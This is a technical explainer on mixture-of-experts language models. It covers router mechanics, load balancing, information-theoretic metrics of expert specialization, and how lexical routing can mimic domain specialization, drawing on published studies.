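# Metrics for expert monosemanticity in mixture-of-experts models, and the problem of lexical specialization

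## What a mixture-of-experts layer is, and what a monosemantic expert would be

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network in which some layers contain many small parallel networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each piece of input. A much smaller learned function, the router, picks the experts that process each piece. In a language model, the piece is a token, which is one occurrence of a word or word piece in a text. Its token type is the vocabulary entry it belongs to. If each word counts as one token, "the cat saw the dog" has five tokens but four token types, because "the" occurs twice.

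The main reason for the design is to save computation. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) described a sparse layer that has up to thousands of experts but uses only a handful for each input, and they used it to build models with as many as 137 billion parameters. OLMoE, a recent, smaller example, is a fully open language model from the Allen Institute for AI and its partners. It has 6.9 billion parameters and uses about 1.3 billion of them for each token (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024, *OLMoE*).

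The word "expert" suggests that each small network has its own subject. If so, a list of those subjects would describe what the layer does. An expert like this would be monosemantic, meaning that a single concept would explain when the model uses it. Researchers disagree about how close real experts come to this. Some find experts that are used more for certain domains, while others find that routing depends mainly on which word is being processed or on syntax.

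### One token through one layer

A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, processes text in a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has a hidden state, a long vector of numbers that holds what the model has computed about that token so far. Attention first mixes in information from other tokens. In an ordinary, or dense, model, the result then passes through a single feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces that network with the router and the experts.

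OLMoE has 64 experts in each layer, of which 8 are active for any token. Take the token "dose" in "The nurse doubled the dose", with hidden state $h$. The router is a matrix with one row of learned weights $w_i$ per expert, and multiplying it by $h$ gives 64 scores:

$$s_i = w_i \cdot h$$

The softmax function then turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{64} e^{s_j}}$$

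Suppose that expert 17 scores 4, seven other experts score 3, and the remaining 56 score 0 (the numbers are invented). Expert 17 then has a probability of about 0.22, each of the seven has 0.08, and each of the 56 has 0.004. Top-k selection, here with $k = 8$, keeps the eight highest. The other 56 experts do no computation for this token. Each of the eight takes the whole of $h$ as its input and returns a vector $E_i(h)$, and the layer's output is the weighted sum

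$$y = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } 8} p_i \, E_i(h)$$

which in this case is 0.22 times the output of expert 17 plus 0.08 times the output of each of the seven. Some models first rescale the eight weights so that they sum to 1. The model adds $y$ to the token's hidden state, and the next layer repeats the procedure with a router and 64 experts of its own.

The router chooses experts separately for each token at each layer, so a statement such as "medical text goes to expert 17" can only describe how often this happens. Experts also work in sets, and there are 4,426,165,368 ways to choose 8 experts from 64, so a subject might correspond to a combination of experts rather than to any single one.

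The router takes a token's hidden state as input, so the word affects routing only through that state. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, note that because the router is a linear map, tokens with similar hidden states must receive similar scores. They checked this on five models and also found that tokens with quite different hidden states sometimes had similar scores, which leaves room for one expert to process dissimilar tokens. A hidden state depends on both the token type and the context. Wang and colleagues expect the token type to dominate in the earliest layers, close to the table that assigns each token type its starting vector. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, they placed "apple" in an everyday context and in a coding context. The two occurrences shared most of their experts in the first layer and fewer in later ones.

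### Load balancing

The equations above allow a router to send every token to the same few experts. Shazeer and colleagues saw this happen in their models and explained why it reinforces itself. Experts that are selected more often receive more training and become more useful, so the router selects them even more. In a model with 256 experts and no correction, the busiest expert carried 17.8 times the average load. Adding two penalty terms reduced this to 1.14 times and improved the model's predictions.

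Current models commonly use a single load-balancing loss, which the training procedure adds to the ordinary prediction error:

$$L = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \, P_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens in a batch that go to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability that the router gives to expert $i$ over the batch. With 64 experts and one active per token, the loss is 1 if tokens are spread evenly and 64 if the router sends every token to one expert with full confidence. OLMoE multiplies the loss by 0.01. When Muennighoff and colleagues left the loss out of a trial run, all tokens in the first layer initially went to one expert. A second expert later received some tokens, and the rest stayed almost unused.

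Load balancing makes it harder for each expert to specialize in one subject. With 8 of 64 experts active per token and perfectly even use, every expert processes one token in eight. The code collection in OLMoE's training data supplies 101 billion of about 4,060 billion tokens, or 2.5 percent. An expert with an even load could process all of that code and would still need four fifths of its tokens from elsewhere. Real loads are only roughly even, but balancing still pushes experts toward mixed subjects, and Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the load-balancing loss may keep experts from specializing in particular domains.

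Whether a model has domain-specialized experts can depend on an engineering choice unrelated to the meaning of text, the size of the batch over which the developer balances expert use. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, note that common training software computes the balancing loss separately on each processor, where a batch may hold only a handful of texts, often from one domain. The router must then spread the tokens of a single piece of code evenly over all experts. They compared models trained this way with models balanced over the whole batch of several hundred texts. With small-batch balancing, experts were chosen at nearly the same rate in every domain, and none took more than 15 percent of code or mathematics tokens. With whole-batch balancing, many experts took over 20 percent of mathematics tokens. They also balanced over small random samples drawn from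 the whole batch, to test whether the number of tokens or their variety made the difference. Prediction quality was almost as good as with whole-batch balancing, so variety was the cause.

### Superposition, polysemanticity and the sparse autoencoder

Interpretability researchers often assume that a model represents each feature, meaning a pattern it has learned such as "this text is legal" or "a bracket is open", as a direction in the space of hidden states. In superposition, a model represents more features than the space has dimensions. The directions then cannot all be at right angles, so an active feature slightly changes the measured strength of others. This interference does little harm as long as few features are active at once. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) compares small artificial networks with and without experts and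 finds less superposition in the mixtures of experts, partly because features that belong to different experts cannot interfere when only one expert is active.

A polysemantic unit, usually a neuron (one number in a network's internal activation vector), responds to several unrelated things. Superposition is a common cause but not the only one. Features can be at right angles to each other without lining up with individual neurons, so that each neuron helps represent several features. Usage of "monosemantic" varies. Chaudhari and colleagues call an expert "more monosemantic" when it shows less superposition. This is a claim about the geometry of the expert's weights, and such an expert may still cover several subjects.

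A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for pulling superposed features apart. It is a separate network that takes an activation vector $x$, expands it into a far longer vector $z$ in which nearly all entries are zero, and rebuilds $x$ from what remains:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Training learns the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ by minimizing the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. Each position in $z$ is one entry in a learned dictionary, called a dictionary feature. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) trained sparse autoencoders for OLMoE with 32,768 dictionary features, of which 32 were active per token. Many dictionary features can be interpreted, for instance as "names of diseases", but the training objective rewards accurate reconstruction, so a person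 or another model has to interpret the features afterwards.

### The neuron, the expert and the router's decision

People use "monosemantic" to describe a neuron inside an expert, the expert as a whole, or the router's decision to use it. Evidence that one of these is monosemantic does not show that the others are.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) tested 12 models on 58 concepts, measuring how well a simple classifier could detect each concept from a single neuron. Neurons inside experts did clearly better than neurons in dense models. The comparison used the best layer and expert found for each concept, so it shows that clean neurons exist somewhere in the model but is weaker evidence about the typical neuron.

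A neuron can be specific to one domain even when the expert that contains it is not. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ranked the neurons of six models by their contribution to text from several domains, including medicine, and kept the top 6.25 percent for each. Two samples from the same domain shared 58 to 74 percent of these neurons, compared with 15 to 24 percent for samples from different domains. Yet the experts containing these neurons were used for several domains, though more for some than for others.

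The router decides which tokens reach an expert, and the expert computes an output from them that is added to the hidden state. Herbst and colleagues note that a selected expert may still contribute little, since its output may be close to zero. An expert may also receive tokens from every subject and do one narrow thing with them, such as promoting a closing bracket. Lasy and colleagues point out that even if an expert's weights represent each of its features cleanly, the cases in which the router selects it may have no common theme. Metrics of expert monosemanticity concern both the whole expert and the router's decision.

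### Concept, grammar or the word itself

Suppose a researcher finds that an expert receives an unusual mix of tokens. There are at least three possible explanations, illustrated below with invented examples.

An expert is conceptually monosemantic if one concept explains when it is used, whatever words express that concept. An expert for heart problems, for example, might receive "infarction" in a journal article, "attack" in "he had a heart attack" and "tightened" in "her chest tightened on the stairs", but not "heart" in "the heart of the city".

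Syntactic specialization depends on grammatical role. For example, an expert might receive "will", "has" and "was" whenever they stand before a main verb, whether in a recipe or a court judgment, but not "will" in "she left a will".

In lexical specialization, the token type determines which expert processes a token. One expert might receive every occurrence of "cell", whether the text is a biology paper, a phone contract or a report on prison conditions. A researcher who looked only at biology papers could easily mistake it for a biology expert.

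Real cases can mix the three. One expert in a translation model that Shazeer and colleagues trained was most active on the word "a" in phrases such as "plays a central" and "taken a leading". The word is always the same, but it also introduces the object of a verb, in phrases about importance or leadership. However, Shazeer and colleagues listed the inputs with the highest gate values, and an expert can look much narrower on those inputs than it is over all the tokens it receives.

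### Entropy and mutual information

Many measures of specialization rest on two quantities from information theory. Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. For outcomes with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$ it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

and with logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a coin that always lands heads has 0.

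Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. Take a sample in which half the tokens come from medical text and half from other text, so that the label "medical or other" has an entropy of 1 bit. Let there be only two experts, with one active per token, and let the router send 90 percent of the medical tokens to expert 1 and 90 percent of the others to expert 2. Anyone who knows which expert a token went to can now guess the label with 90 percent accuracy, and the remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits. The mutual information is the difference:

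$$I(\text{label}; \text{expert}) = H(\text{label}) - H(\text{label} \mid \text{expert}) = 1 - 0.47 = 0.53 \text{ bits}$$

The figure would be 0 bits if the router's choices were unrelated to the label, and 1 bit if they separated the two kinds of text perfectly. The value of 0.53 could come from a router that responds to medical meaning, or from one that merely sends the words "dose", "patient" and "tumour" to expert 1 wherever they occur.

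### What follows from a label

That ambiguity matters in practice because people act on descriptions of experts. Lasy and colleagues cite work in which removing half of a model's experts left most of its ability to write code intact, and other work in which disabling a small set of experts switched safety refusals on and off. Someone who reads "this expert handles medicine" may keep that expert in a slimmed-down model for a hospital, disable it in a product that should not give medical advice, or monitor it to detect conversations about health. Each use assumes that the expert responds to the concept of medicine. If it responds to the word "patient" instead, disabling it may affect how the model handles "please be patient" but not how it handles a plainly worded question about chest pain. Lasy and colleagues also describe an expert used for both medical conditions and electronic components,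 so the label "medicine" would cover only part of its use. Herbst and colleagues, who favour labelling experts, warn against trusting short descriptions too much and advise treating them as tentative until tests on altered inputs confirm them.

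## How a router that reads only the word can pass the tests

Descriptions such as "the medicine expert" are often based on counts. A researcher runs text from known domains through a model, records which experts the router picks for each token, and looks for experts that receive an unusual mix of domains. Several statistics summarize these counts, and a router that reads only the token type, not its context, can score well on most of them.

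### Statistics computed from the counts

Each token in the sample has a domain label $D$ (such as code or law), a token type $V$ and an expert $E$. If the router picks $k$ experts per token, researchers can give each pick weight $1/k$, so that $E$ is one of the $k$ experts drawn at random.

Routing entropy describes one domain $d$. It is low if a few experts receive most of that domain's tokens:

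$$H(E \mid D=d) = -\sum_e P(e \mid d)\,\log_2 P(e \mid d)$$

When a router picks $k$ experts per token, no expert can take more than $1/k$ of a domain's picks, so the domain's routing entropy cannot fall below $\log_2 k$. In OLMoE, with 8 of 64 experts active, it lies between 3 and 6 bits. In *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) computed routing entropy for languages in Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba. It was highest for English and Chinese, which dominate the training data, and lowest for languages with little training data, such as Bengali and Swahili.

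Chen and colleagues treat the measure as supplementary because it does not show whether a language shares its favourite experts with other languages. A router that sent every token of every language to the same eight experts would have the lowest possible routing entropy throughout and no specialization at all. The specialization score in *DBES* (2026), which rises as expert use within one domain becomes more concentrated, has the same weakness if a researcher reads it alone. Mutual information avoids the problem, because it compares the spread within each domain with the spread of all tokens:

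$$I(E;D) = H(E) - \sum_d P(d)\,H(E \mid D=d)$$

Label entropy describes one expert instead of one domain. It is low if the expert sees few domains:

$$H(D \mid E=e) = -\sum_d P(d \mid e)\,\log_2 P(d \mid e)$$

An unbalanced sample lowers label entropy for every expert. If 90 percent of the sample is prose and the rest shares one other label, an expert that receives tokens at random has a label entropy of only 0.47 bits. *MoE Routing Testbed* (Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler related metric called "routing purity", which is the share of an expert's tokens that come from its most common domain, averaged over experts.

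Lift corrects for the make-up of the sample by dividing a domain's share of the expert's tokens by its share of all tokens:

$$\text{lift}(d,e) = \frac{P(d \mid e)}{P(d)}$$

A lift of 1 means that the expert receives tokens from the domain as often as chance would suggest. Lasy and colleagues found roughly this pattern in the Pile, a public text collection, with experts receiving its subsets in nearly the same proportions as the collection contains them. An expert can have a high lift for a rare domain even when that domain makes up a small share of its tokens. Code makes up 2.5 percent of OLMoE's training data, so an expert whose tokens are only 5 percent code has a lift of 2 for code.

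Vocabulary concentration ignores domains and looks at the words:

$$H(V \mid E=e) = -\sum_v P(v \mid e)\,\log_2 P(v \mid e)$$

A low value relative to the entropy $H(V)$ of the whole sample means that the expert's tokens come from a small part of the vocabulary. Herbst and colleagues use a related score over vocabulary clusters. The score is 0 if an expert's mix of clusters matches the layer average.

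### Gate entropy and the name "routing entropy"

Gate entropy uses neither labels nor counts. It is the entropy of the probabilities $p_i$ that the router computes for a single token:

$$H_{\text{gate}} = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The gate entropy for the token "dose" in the previous section is 4.30 bits out of a possible 6. Gate entropy measures how confident the router is about a token. Suppose a layer has two experts, A and B, and activates one per token. A router that sends all code to A and all prose to B separates the domains perfectly, but if it chooses each time with probabilities of only 0.51 to 0.49, its gate entropy is nearly 1 bit, the maximum. A router that sends everything to A with certainty has a gate entropy of 0, even though it doesn't separate the domains at all.

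Many papers call this quantity "routing entropy". *Grassmannian Mixture-of-Experts* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) uses the name in a theorem about the routing of a single token, and *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) computes a "routing entropy" for each test sample and averages the results. *MoRE* (2026) instead uses the name for the evenness of the total load, $H(E)$, with all tokens pooled.

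A single paper can mix these meanings. Shihab and colleagues also report an entropy of 2.05 for a router with eight experts that assigns each word to a fixed expert. Such a router gives all its weight to one expert for every token, so its gate entropy is 0. The reported value is close to 2.08, the natural logarithm of 8, which suggests that the column measures how evenly the load is spread across experts. *Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?* (2026) avoids the confusion by reporting two usage figures, a "local" one from each sample's routing weights and a "global" one from the average of those weights. These figures don't measure specialization, because they don't use domain labels.

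### Two routers and four words

An invented example, not taken from any published study, shows how the other statistics behave. Code and prose each supply half of a corpus that has only four words, with these shares:

| | "{" | "return" | "the" | "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Prose | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The layer has two experts and sends each token to one of them. The word router sends "{" and "return" to expert A and "the" and "and" to expert B in any text. The domain router sends every token of code to A and every token of prose to B.

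Under the word router, A receives 80 percent of the code tokens and 20 percent of the prose tokens. Since the domains are equally large, 80 percent of A's tokens are code, and the lift is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. The label entropy for shares of 0.8 and 0.2 is 0.722 bits, so the mutual information is 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits. A's tokens divide equally between two words, so their vocabulary entropy is 1 bit. Under the domain router, A receives all four words in the proportions 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, so the vocabulary entropy is 1.722 bits. Expert B mirrors A under both routers.

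| Statistic | Word router | Domain router |
|---|---|---|
| Routing entropy $H(E \mid D=d)$ | 0.722 | 0 |
| Label entropy $H(D \mid E=e)$ | 0.722 | 0 |
| Lift of the expert's main domain | 1.6 | 2 |
| $I(E;D)$, in bits | 0.278 | 1 |
| $H(V \mid E=e)$, in bits (whole corpus: 2) | 1 | 1.722 |

A researcher who saw only the word router's column would probably call A a code expert. That label would be wrong whenever prose mentions a return ticket or a programmer writes "the" in a comment. Vocabulary concentration is even more misleading, because it ranks the word router as the more specialized of the two. A low $H(V \mid E=e)$ suggests lexical specialization, and an expert that follows a broad concept should have a higher value.

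The domain router scores better on the domain statistics here, but only because it is perfect. A noisy domain router that picks the right expert three times in four, regardless of the word, would have a mutual information of 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 bits. This is less than the word router's 0.278 bits, even though only the noisy router responds to the domain.

### Holding the word constant

The remedy is to find out what the expert reveals about the domain once the token type is known. Conditional mutual information measures this:

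$$I(E;D \mid V) = H(D \mid V) - H(D \mid V, E)$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the domain that remains once the word is known. In the example, "{" comes from code 80 percent of the time and the other words are equally lopsided, so this term is 0.722 bits. The second term is the uncertainty that remains once the expert is also known. With the word router, the word determines the expert, so the second term is also 0.722 bits and the difference is 0. With the domain router, the expert determines the domain, so the second term is 0 and the difference is 0.722 bits. For the noisy domain router, the difference is 0.123 bits. The control therefore ranks both domain routers above the word router, unlike plain mutual information.

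It also yields a ceiling. There are two ways to add up the information that word and expert jointly carry about the domain, and the totals must agree:

$$I(E;D) + I(V;D \mid E) = I(V;D) + I(E;D \mid V)$$

For any router that sees only the token type, the last term is 0. Mutual information is never negative, so

$$I(E;D) \le I(V;D)$$

The right-hand side depends only on the labelled text, so a researcher can compute it without running a model. In the example it is 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits, exactly what the word router achieves. A measured $I(E;D)$ above this ceiling proves that the router uses more than the word, but a value below it is inconclusive, as the noisy domain router shows.

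A router that reads only the word can score high on real text. Falke and colleagues built a test corpus from Wikipedia in eight languages and trained a classifier to name the language. The classifier had no attention, so it saw only one token at a time, and it was right for 79 percent of tokens. Eight equally large languages have an entropy of 3 bits. By Fano's inequality, which links a classifier's error rate to the uncertainty that remains after its prediction, 79 percent accuracy means the predictions provide at least 1.67 of those bits. A router that copied this classifier and gave each language its own experts would reach more than half of the maximum score without any context.

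### Domains that share no words

The control works only where domains overlap in vocabulary. If the example had "{" and "return" only in code and "the" and "and" only in prose, the word would always reveal the domain, so $H(D \mid V)$ would be 0 and $I(E;D \mid V)$ would be 0 for every router. The word router and the domain router would then make the same choice on every token, and no statistic computed on this corpus could tell them apart, however large the sample. Telling them apart would take different text, such as prose that contains the word "return". This is why some experiments place one word in contrasting contexts.

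A router that reads only the word could do well on some published tests because of how they were designed. Falke and colleagues chose languages with different scripts, such as Thai, Hebrew and Korean, to make the domains easy to separate. They then computed routing purity only over the tokens that a classifier had assigned to the right language with high confidence, about half of the total. For those tokens, the word alone is nearly enough to identify the language, so even a purity of 100 percent could come from a router that recognizes only characters. Purity on this corpus can still serve their purpose of comparing load-balancing methods, but it cannot distinguish lexical from conceptual specialization. Language counts such as those of Chen and colleagues have the same limit wherever the scripts differ, as they do between Bengali and English.

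The conditional mutual information cannot exceed $H(D \mid V)$, so a study can report $H(D \mid V)$ next to the result. If $H(D \mid V)$ is small, a result near 0 is weak evidence about the router.

### Context without concepts

A clearly positive $I(E;D \mid V)$ shows that something other than the current word affects the choice of expert, but it need not be a concept. Suppose a router for the four-word corpus ignores the current word and uses only the previous one, sending the token to A after "{" or "return" and to B after "the" or "and". If each document's words are drawn independently from its domain's distribution, this router scores 0.182 bits on the control. That is higher than the noisy domain router's 0.123, even though the previous-word router identifies the domain no better than the word router does.

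Falke and colleagues saw the same effect in their classifier. Adding attention made its accuracy nearly perfect, because it could then label a digit or punctuation mark correctly whenever a language-specific token was in its context. A router's input is hidden states that attention has already mixed, so it could send a full stop to a "Hindi expert" just because a Hindi letter is nearby.

Position in the text can have the same effect. If the code files in a sample are longer than the prose documents, a router that treats late tokens differently from early ones will appear to specialize in code. Grammar can also have this effect. "Return" is a verb in a program and often a noun in prose, so a router that separated verbs from nouns would score above 0 even though its specialization is syntactic.

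Researchers can add such factors to the condition and compute, for instance, $I(E;D \mid V, V_{\text{previous}})$, which is 0 for the previous-word router. The data needed grows quickly, because a vocabulary of 50,000 token types has 2.5 billion possible pairs, and most will occur rarely or never in a sample.

### Small samples

Rare combinations inflate the estimate. For example, a word might occur twice in a sample, once in code and once in prose, while the router picks one of two experts at random with equal probability. Half of the time, the two occurrences go to different experts, so the expert seems to predict the domain perfectly and the estimate is 1 bit. Otherwise the estimate is 0. It therefore averages half a bit, although the true value is 0.

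For large samples, a standard approximation gives the size of this upward bias when the router's choice is in truth unrelated to the domain:

$$\text{bias} \approx \frac{n_V\,(n_E - 1)(n_D - 1)}{2N \ln 2} \text{ bits}$$

Here $n_V$, $n_E$ and $n_D$ are the numbers of token types, experts and domains, and $N$ is the number of tokens. With 10,000 token types, 64 experts, ten domains and ten million tokens, the bias is about 0.41 bits, which a reader could easily mistake for a finding. The approximation assumes that all combinations are reasonably common and that any word can reach any expert, so it is only a rough guide for real text. The estimate for a strict word router is exactly 0 at any sample size, because each word always goes to the same expert.

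Words that occur only once in the sample also inflate the estimate of the ceiling, $I(V;D)$, because each appears in a single domain and so seems to identify it. When there are many such words, a router that does use context may fail to exceed the estimate.

One check is to shuffle the domain labels among the occurrences of each word and recompute the statistic. Shuffling removes any real link between expert and domain within a word, so the remaining value is bias, which the researcher can subtract. This correction is too small if many tokens come from the same document, because they share a domain, a topic and often a writer, and shuffling them one by one treats them as independent. It is safer to split the sample by document. The researcher fits two predictors of the domain on one part, one using only the word and the other using the word and the expert, and compares them on the other part.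 Chance patterns do not carry over to new documents, so they no longer make the expert seem more informative than it is.

### A layer that routes by word on purpose

*Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models* (Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2021) describes a router that uses only the token's identity. It replaces the learned router with a lookup table, fixed before training, that assigns each token type to one expert. The simplest version assigned token types at random. The main version took them in order of frequency, most frequent first, and gave each to the expert with the lightest load so far. The chosen expert still received the token's hidden state, so its output could depend on context even though the choice of expert could not.

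They compared the hash with the Switch Transformer, whose learned router uses the hidden state to pick one expert per token, and with a dense model that does about the same amount of computation. They scored the models by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same uncertainty as the model's predictions, so lower is better.

| Validation perplexity | Dense model | Learned router (Switch) | Fixed hash |
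|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, one layer of 64 experts | 24.90 | 23.65 | 23.16 |
| Reddit, one layer of 128 experts | 24.90 | 23.52 | 22.89 |
| Reddit, five layers of 16 experts | 24.90 | 23.00 | 23.21 |
| Mixed English text, one layer of 64 experts | 28.85 | 27.41 | 26.99 |
| Wikipedia, 16 experts, 8,008 token types | 12.58 | 11.67 | 11.58 |
| Wikipedia, 16 experts, 267,739 token types | 33.09 | 31.76 | 32.32 |

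The hash did better than the learned router with many experts in a single layer. The learned router did better with the very large vocabulary, and with five layers of 16 experts after Roller and colleagues had tuned its load balancing. In a larger test, with models of 4.5 billion parameters, the hash outperformed BASE Layers, a learned method that forces an even assignment of tokens, at every point in training.

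Roller and colleagues also tested which information the routing needs, using further variants with one layer of 64 experts on the Reddit data. A hash of the token's position gave a perplexity of 25.07, slightly worse than the dense model, so dividing tokens among experts is not useful in itself. A hash of the previous token gave 24.16, and a hash of the previous and current tokens together gave 24.19. Both used some context but no concept, and both did worse than a hash of the current token alone. When the Switch router received the token type in place of the hidden state, and so lost its access to context, its perplexity fell slightly, from 23.65 to 23.43.

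Roller and colleagues grouped similar token types into clusters and gave each cluster to one expert, which should produce experts with recognizable themes. Surprisingly, perplexity was 23.90, clearly worse than the 23.22 of a random assignment. When they instead spread the members of each cluster over all the experts, perplexity fell back to 23.17. Their explanation is that similar words need the finest distinctions, which are easier to learn when the words don't share an expert.

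The design also determines the metric values. With 8,008 token types and 64 experts, each expert receives about 125 types, so vocabulary concentration is high. If several common programming words happen to share an expert, that expert has a lift for code above 1. The conditional mutual information is exactly 0.

These results show that accurate prediction is poor evidence that routing follows concepts, though they do not show that learned routers are lexical. Lasy and colleagues, for example, infer from the good performance of mixture-of-experts models that their routing exploits structure in text. The hash results weaken that inference for any structure beyond word identity. Falke and colleagues trained 98 small model configurations on an ordinary mix of text and compared prediction error on that text with a combined score for specialization and even use of experts, measured on the eight-language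 corpus. The rank correlation was only −0.28. When they used the eight-language corpus for training and for measuring prediction error as well, it was −0.80.

Roller and colleagues suggested that their results might mean that none of the learned methods of the time routed particularly well. Hash routing did worse in a later comparison by Shihab and colleagues, who trained models of 350 million parameters with eight experts per layer. They measured a perplexity of 20.3 for hash routing, 19.1 for Switch and 18.7 for a learned router that uses two experts per token and so does more computation. Hash routing was the weakest of the eight routers they tested, though also the best balanced. It was a baseline in their paper, which proposes a different router. The number of experts may also explain part of the difference. Roller and colleagues had found hash routing and Switch nearly equal at 16 experts,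 with perplexities of 24.01 and 24.00, and hash routing did better than Switch as the number grew. They supposed that learning where to send a token matters most when there are few experts to choose from.

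## Counting which kinds of text reach each expert

Researchers have computed these statistics on real models using three kinds of label: the subject or source of a text, its language, and the part of speech of each token. Counts by subject are mostly nearly even, whereas counts by language or part of speech are heavily skewed, sometimes in the same model.

### Subjects, sources and programming languages

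Mixtral, an early open model from Mistral AI, has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. Lasy and colleagues list its developers' paper, *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), among the analyses that struggled to find clear patterns of specialization. But *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models* (Antoine, Béchet and Langlais, 2024) cites the same paper as giving some hint that experts specialize in syntax.

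Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) published more detailed counts in *OpenMoE* for a family of open models they had trained, with 32 experts per layer and two active per token. They ran text from RedPajama, an open training collection, through the model and charted the share of tokens that each expert received from each part of the collection. The parts included books, scientific papers, Wikipedia and GitHub code. Each expert's share was nearly the same for every part, though expert 21 received a slightly larger share of code and expert 10 a slightly larger share of books. They also compared four programming languages, Assembly, BlitzMax, Java and Python, and again found no significant specialization, although the first two are much rarer in training data than the others.

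The differences were clearer on MT-Bench, a set of test conversations sorted by task, and clearest for mathematics. Xue and colleagues suggest this is because mathematical text contains more special symbols. They found that expert 21, where most of the code and mathematics data tended to go, also tended to receive the tokens "=", "and" and the line break. The little domain specialization they saw may therefore be lexical. Position is another possible cause, because neighbouring positions in a text tended to use similar experts. They based these findings on charts of a single layer, the third with experts, after seeing no significant differences between layers.

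Lasy and colleagues later found that experts receive the Pile's subsets in nearly the same proportions as the subsets have in the whole collection, which agrees with these charts. The experts may still be selective. They point out that text contains far more narrow topics than any layer has experts, so each expert must handle several. They argue that a router does better to combine unrelated topics in one expert, because unrelated topics seldom occur together and so interfere less.

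A count by broad subject would miss such an arrangement. Suppose that four topics are equally common, and that expert A receives all text on anatomy and contract law while expert B receives all text on pharmacology and criminal law. With four topic labels, the mutual information between expert and label is 1 bit, the maximum for two experts. If the researcher merges the topics into "medicine" and "law", each expert receives equal amounts of both, and the mutual information is 0. Merging labels can lower mutual information but never raise it. An even count by subject is therefore good evidence that no expert specializes in a whole subject, but weak evidence that none specializes in narrower topics.

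### One group of experts for every subject

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked whether different subjects use different groups of experts. They sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, into nine domains, such as mathematics, biology with medicine, and business with law. For each question, they recorded the router's probabilities for all experts at the last token. They then averaged these probabilities over each domain and listed the $k$ experts with the highest averages, where $k$ is the number of experts the model uses per token.

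They compared the lists of two domains by their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. They also computed a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if all experts have equal weight and approaches 1 if one expert has all of it.

| | OLMoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts per layer | 64 | 64 | 128 |
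| Experts used per token ($k$) | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Jaccard similarity, average | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Jaccard similarity, lowest | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Gini coefficient, measured | 0.896 | 0.921 | 0.947 |
| Gini coefficient if the same $k$ experts always shared the weight equally | 0.875 | 0.906 | 0.938 |

Two lists of eight experts drawn at random from 64 would share one expert on average, whereas lists with a similarity of 0.87 share between seven and eight. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has two extra experts that process every token. Its developers intended them to take over general work so that the others could specialize, but the others overlapped as much as the experts in the other two models.

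The number of experts explains why the Gini coefficient rises from model to model. If the same $k$ of $N$ experts always shared the weight equally, the coefficient would be $1 - k/N$ (the last row of the table), which rises at least as much as the measured values do. Wang, Xu and colleagues observe that the coefficient is highest in the model with the most experts and infer that larger pools make a few experts more dominant, but the coefficient is weaker evidence for this than it seems.

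Wang, Xu and colleagues call the stable core of each layer a "Standing Committee". Candidates must be on the top-$k$ list in more than 80 percent of domains, which means at least eight of the nine. From these, they keep the experts that no other candidate beats on both average rank and steadiness of rank. The committees had one to five members. In the layer-by-layer results, they carried more than half of the routing weight in only 15 of 90 layers, although Wang, Xu and colleagues describe them as consistently carrying most of it. In OLMoE their share was between 14.5 and 44.0 percent.

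Committee members also carry little more weight than any expert would if the router always selected it. In OLMoE's eighth layer, the two committee members hold 29.7 percent of the weight, while any two of eight equally weighted experts would hold 25 percent. The finding is thus mainly that the same experts appear in nearly every domain's list, and which experts qualify depends on the choice of $k$. When Wang, Xu and colleagues repeated the procedure on OLMoE with lists of six experts instead of eight, only 39 percent of the original members remained, and with lists of four, only 17 percent did.

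The choice of the last token may explain much of the overlap. Multiple-choice prompts often end with the same few characters, such as the word "Answer" and a colon. If these prompts did so, a router that depended only on the token's identity would select the same experts for every question in the benchmark, and the similarity between domains would be 1. Also, if loads are even roughly balanced, an expert that receives nearly all last tokens of exam questions must receive fewer of the other tokens. Its place on the committee may then reflect how exam questions end and be weak evidence about its role in general text.

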